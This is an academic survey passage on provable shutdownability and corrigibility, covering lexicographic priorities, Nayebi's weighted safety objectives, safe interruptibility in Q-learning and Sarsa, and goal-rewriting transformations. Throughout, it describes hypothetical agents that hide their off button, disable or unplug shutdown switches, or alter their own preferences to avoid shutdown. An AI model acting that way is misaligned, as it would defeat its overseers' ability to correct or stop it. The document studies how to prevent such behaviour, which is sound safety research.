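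An agent might also change its own preferences. Because its preferences violate independence, some series of trades could leave it worse off, and it might try to protect itself by starting to care about when it is shut down. Thornley expects such changes to be difficult and resource-intensive, and thinks a neutral agent would make them in the way that used the fewest resources, without hiding them. People would then have a chance to shut it down before it changed, if they were watching.

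## Guarantees from ranked priorities and from learning rules

Thornley's agents give up completeness. Designers could instead give up continuity by ranking obedience to a shutdown command above every other aim, whatever the stakes. They could also keep the agent's preferences unchanged and choose a learning rule that ignores interruptions.

### Why a large bonus is not enough

Suppose our delivery robot values each parcel at 1 and gets a bonus of 100 for obeying a command to shut down. It obeys if ignoring the command would let it deliver another 50 parcels, but carries on if it could deliver another 101. Raising the bonus to 1,000 only raises the limit to 1,000 parcels. A small chance of a big gain can also outweigh the bonus, because a 1% chance of a job worth 200,000 is worth 2,000 to the robot.

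*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* applies this argument to an AI working through a series of tasks. The bonus would have to grow with the number of tasks, and that number has no upper limit. An infinite bonus would not help, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5, so the robot would have no reason to deliver five parcels instead of three.

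Benavoli and colleagues therefore use lexicographic priority and give each option two scores. The first is 1 if the robot follows the latest command about shutting down and 0 if it does not. The second measures the robot's work and matters only when the first scores are equal. Obeying and delivering nothing, (1, 0), beats disobeying and delivering a million parcels, (0, 1,000,000). If the robot obeys in both options, the one with more deliveries ranks higher, so (1, 5) beats (1, 3).

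If the robot can never deliver more than 50 parcels, a bonus of 51 for obeying ranks all certain outcomes in the same order as lexicographic priority does. The two designs differ when there is risk. A robot with the bonus will accept a 1% chance of disobeying to deliver one more parcel, because the risk lowers its expected utility by 0.51 and the parcel adds 1. Under lexicographic priority, it will not accept any added chance of disobeying, however many parcels it could deliver.

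### A priority that follows the command

Benavoli and colleagues set three requirements. The robot must never block a shutdown when people tell it to shut down, and must never cause one when they tell it to stay on. The third, independence, is that the human's preference between on and off does not depend on the task, and the human's ranking of tasks does not depend on whether the robot is on or off.

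Independence lets them write the total value as a shutdown value plus a task value. They then prove that the shutdown value must change with the command. Suppose the tasks differ in value by up to 10. The robot is sure never to block a shutdown only if being off is worth over 10 more than being on, and sure never to cause one only if being on is worth over 10 more than being off. No fixed pair of values meets both conditions, so being off must be worth more than being on after a shutdown command and less after the other command.

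The independence assumption suits an emergency stop but is less natural for an aircraft's autopilot, because whether we want the autopilot off may depend on whether it is landing the plane. Benavoli and colleagues answer that a qualified pilot can take over, or the system can move to a safe state.

A more serious problem is that a robot delivers nothing while it is off, so its work score depends on which command it gets. The earlier robot can hide its button, which cuts the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1 and the value of its uninterrupted work from 10 to 9. It would obey any press, so its first score is 1 either way. Its expected work is 5 if it leaves the button alone and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 if it hides the button, so it hides the button. It is therefore not shutdownable, even though it always obeys. The theorem does not cover this case because its model has the command arrive before the robot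 acts. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they leave time out of their model.

They also doubt that a robot would learn the right priority from examples of human choices. If the examples leave out the command, the robot learns whichever of "on" and "off" people chose more often. If the examples include the command but there are too few of them, the robot may obey in some situations and not in others. They recommend building in the top priority and having the robot learn only the task values, but leave open how to do this.

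For a system whose objectives nobody wrote down, we would need evidence that it has such a priority, and behaviour alone can't settle the question. A robot that has refused every offer of up to a million parcels to disobey may rank obedience first, or it may just value obedience as much as two million parcels.

### When the top priority never ties

Under a strict ranking, even a slight effect on a higher priority outweighs any gain on a lower one. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot whose first rule is "do not kill". Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so the robot might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee. They argue that shutdown is easier to handle, because the command is clear and designers can plan for its consequences.

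But the same problem can arise with shutdown. Suppose the robot's radio would pick up a shutdown command with probability 0.9999 on one route and 0.9998 on another, but the second route lets it deliver 100 parcels instead of one. If its first aim is to maximise the chance of obeying, it takes the first route. Almost any action changes reception a little, so parcels would hardly ever affect its decisions.

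The model avoids this because the robot chooses directly between on and off, which makes ties common. We could avoid it in practice by scoring only the robot's response to commands it has received. The robot would then deliver its parcels, but it would have no reason to stay within radio range.

### Nayebi's five objectives

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) adds objectives that protect the switch and the people using it. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores. The weights in this table are our example, for a task worth between −10 and 10.

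| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | 300 |
| Keep the switch working | 0, or down to −1 if the chance that it works changes | 200 |
| Tell the truth | 1 or −1 | 150 |
| Avoid side effects | 0, or down to −1 as other goals become easier or harder to achieve | 100 |
| Do the task | −10 to 10 | 1 |

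If the agent waits, the first score adds 300, so its total is at least 300 − 150 − 100 − 10 = 40, even if it lies, has the worst side effects and fails at the task. If it acts without approval, its total is at most −300 + 150 + 10 = −140, so it always waits. Similar comparisons show that it also tells the truth and minimises side effects before it considers the task.

Nayebi proves this for a single round of the off-switch game, with any weights that are far enough apart. The agent is rewarded for waiting regardless of what it believes, so the result holds even if the human is irrational or knows less than the agent. The result is modest, because the designers have made waiting the agent's most valuable activity. It also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If the action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything, a perfectly corrigible agent will take the action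 and do harm.

Nayebi's agent maximises a single weighted sum, so it is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser and satisfies continuity, even though Nayebi calls the ranking lexicographic. Large finite weights are enough to enforce the ranking because the task has a maximum value. Nayebi also proves that no single reward makes an agent corrigible in every environment, partly because an agent might find an action that replaces all its later rewards with a bigger constant. The weighted sum is also a single reward, and the positive theorems avoid this problem only because their model leaves that action out.

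The crowding-out objection applies to side effects, because the other safety scores are either two-valued or unchanged when the agent waits. For the proof, Nayebi assumes that every side effect that counts gets at least a minimum penalty. In our example the minimum is 0.5, which lowers the agent's total score by 50, while the task score can vary by at most 20. The agent will therefore give up the best possible delivery to avoid the smallest side effect that counts. If the minimum penalty were 0.01, the weight on side effects would have to be above 2,000 to guarantee this.

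In a 2026 workshop version, Nayebi suggests two ways to handle very small effects. Designers could round each effect up to the next multiple of a fixed step, but then even a trivial effect counts as a full step and rules out more of the task. Or they could ignore effects below a certain size, which lets ordinary work go ahead. But effects just above the cut-off still get penalties close to zero, so the proof again needs a minimum penalty.

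The top objective also has a drawback. The agent asks for approval whenever it can, so over many rounds a delivery robot would need permission for every move.

### Errors, and more than one round

The guarantee still limits failures when a policy is slightly worse than optimal. In our example, acting without approval scores at least 180 points less than waiting, so a policy whose average score is within 1 point of the best possible acts without approval with probability at most 1/180. The margins for lying and for side effects are 180 and 30 points, so the total chance of a failure is at most 1/180 + 1/180 + 1/30, or about 4.4%.

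The agent may also have learned the scores imperfectly. If its estimate of the weighted total is never wrong by more than m, Nayebi adds 4m to the shortfall, so an error of 0.25 doubles our limit to 8.9%. Raising the safety weights does not remove this problem, because it also magnifies errors in the safety scores. The abstract describes the error as a mean squared error, but the proof assumes a limit on the largest error in any situation, and a neural network that is accurate on average may still be badly wrong in an emergency.

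The extension to many rounds is much weaker. Acting without approval now might put the agent in a better position later, so the margin in each round must exceed anything the agent could gain afterwards. With our weights, this requires a discount factor γ below about 0.019, so a reward one round away counts for less than a fiftieth of an immediate one. Nayebi puts the limit at one half, and lower for side effects, but considers raising only one weight at a time. The weights must add up to over 4.5 times the weight on side effects, and the margin for side effects is at most that weight, so no choice of weights allows a γ of 0.1 or more.

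Steep discounting also makes later failures hard to rule out, because they barely reduce the total score. If γ is 0.01 and there are three rounds, the limit on the chance of failure includes a factor of 1 + 100 + 10,000. To keep that limit below 5% with our weights, the combined error would have to be under about 0.00006 points. So the theorem is of little use for an agent that plans ahead.

The single-round result is more promising as a way to steer systems. The proof depends only on how well a policy scores, so the system need not contain the five objectives or maximise anything. Designers would have to measure all five themselves and show that the system scores close to the best possible wherever they use it. Requiring a near-best score is a competence assumption, like the regret bounds in earlier sections, but here the designers choose what counts as success.

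No general test for unsafe agents could replace this evidence. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible. We could build an agent that misbehaves only if some other program halts, and no general method can predict whether that program will halt. Nayebi also shows that checking a limited number of steps is more tractable.

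### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

The remaining guarantees concern how an agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, staff shut the robot down and bring it inside. These interruptions lower the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. A more capable robot might instead learn to disable its shutdown button.

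They first treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. When someone presses the button, the robot follows a separate interruption policy, such as standing still. The robot is safely interruptible if the policy it would follow without further interruptions still approaches the best one for the original task, whatever the pattern of interruptions during learning. The strong version of the definition requires the gap in value between these two policies to shrink to zero with probability 1, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time.

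Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate a value Q for each action in each state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and reaching state s′, Q-learning makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Sarsa instead uses the value of the action that the agent actually takes in s′.

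Suppose going outside earns 0, carrying a box then earns 1, and γ is 0.9. Staff interrupt half the trips, and an interrupted robot stands still and earns 0. Q-learning uses the value of the better action, carrying, so its value for going outside becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. This is more than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot goes out. Sarsa also counts the times the robot had to stand still, so its value for going outside becomes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This is less than 0.6, so the robot stays in.

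Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa, in general, is not. They make Sarsa safely interruptible by updating it with an action drawn from the robot's uninterrupted policy, even if the interruption made the robot do something else. They also prove the weak version of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that no computer could run, which learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment.

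### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof for Q-learning requires that the robot can get from any state to any other, so, like the world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues, it does not cover permanent shutdown. The robot must also try every action in every state infinitely often. Interruptions could prevent this if the button always worked, so a press must have some chance of failing, and that chance falls to zero over time. In one schedule from Orseau and Armstrong, a press at step t works with probability 1 − c/log t, where c is between 0 and 1. If c is 1, about 7% of presses still fail after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but gives the robot fewer chances to explore in the states where people interrupt it.

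We also can't infer how well the robot will behave after any particular number of steps, because the theorem concerns only the limit. The theorem doesn't automatically extend to other algorithms either. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether designers can easily make policy-search methods safely interruptible. These methods adjust the policy directly. They include PPO, one of the algorithms Cullen and colleagues used in their shutdown experiments.

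The guarantee also requires that the interruption replace the robot's action. If staff instead pick the robot up and carry it indoors, Q-learning treats this as an ordinary result of going outside, and the robot learns to avoid going outside.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a further problem when several agents learn together. In their example, Adam and Bob ride in self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front. Adam often brakes by hand, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, which deters Adam from braking even on snow. This can happen even if each car uses an algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own.

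With several learners there may be no single best policy to approach, so El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that agents keep exploring and that what they learn from a given action in a given state not depend on how often people interrupt them. Q-learning meets the second requirement if every agent can see what all the others do. If agents see only their own actions, it can fail even in very simple games, because each agent learns from the others' interrupted behaviour. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that agents can solve this by detecting interruptions and removing the affected observations before they learn. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that deleting interrupted histories may itself bias a learner, so it matters which observations are removed. Even when both requirements are met, interruptions can push the agents towards one stable pattern of behaviour over another.

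These results are attractive for steering systems because they do not require knowing what objective a trained system has ended up with. They do require a known learning rule and a reward for the original task. If we have only the finished system, we cannot tell whether interruptions shaped it. Developers who control the training could train one copy with interruptions and one without, then compare how the two behave when nobody interrupts them. This would test the property directly, but only in the situations they try.

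### Rewriting the goal

Hudson (2025) objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* that safe interruptibility works only if the states the agent learns about exclude the agent itself and the shutdown signal. Hudson's alternative changes the reward but still has the agent maximise it. The method covers any change to an agent's goal, including shutdown, which it treats as switching the goal to shutting down immediately.

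The designers first give the agent the option to reject updates to its goal without penalty. They then give it an immediate reward for each action, equal to how much that action would achieve under the original goal if the agent rejected updates. The agent considers only this immediate reward, so it has no reason to care what its goal will be later. Finally, the designers add a small bonus for accepting updates.

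Suppose a task is worth 10, unplugging the off switch first costs 1, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Action | Reject updates | Accept updates |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 10 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch, then do the task | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent gains nothing by unplugging the switch, because its rewards are already calculated as if no update will affect it, so it does the task and accepts updates. Hudson proves that this works for any goal in which preventing updates has no value in itself. He also proves that the agent performs as well as before until someone sends an update, under a condition on how the environment responds to the agent's goal. Two small grid-world experiments showed that agents can learn such goals.

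As with Thornley's neutral agents, the guarantee does not cover cases where the agent loses nothing by interfering, so Hudson advises designers to ensure that the agent loses something if it disrupts the update channel.

The transformation also starts from a reward function, so we cannot apply it to a system whose objectives nobody wrote down. Developers could transform the reward they use in training, but they would need accurate predictions of what each action would achieve without updates. They would also need evidence that the trained system pursues the new reward outside the training environment.
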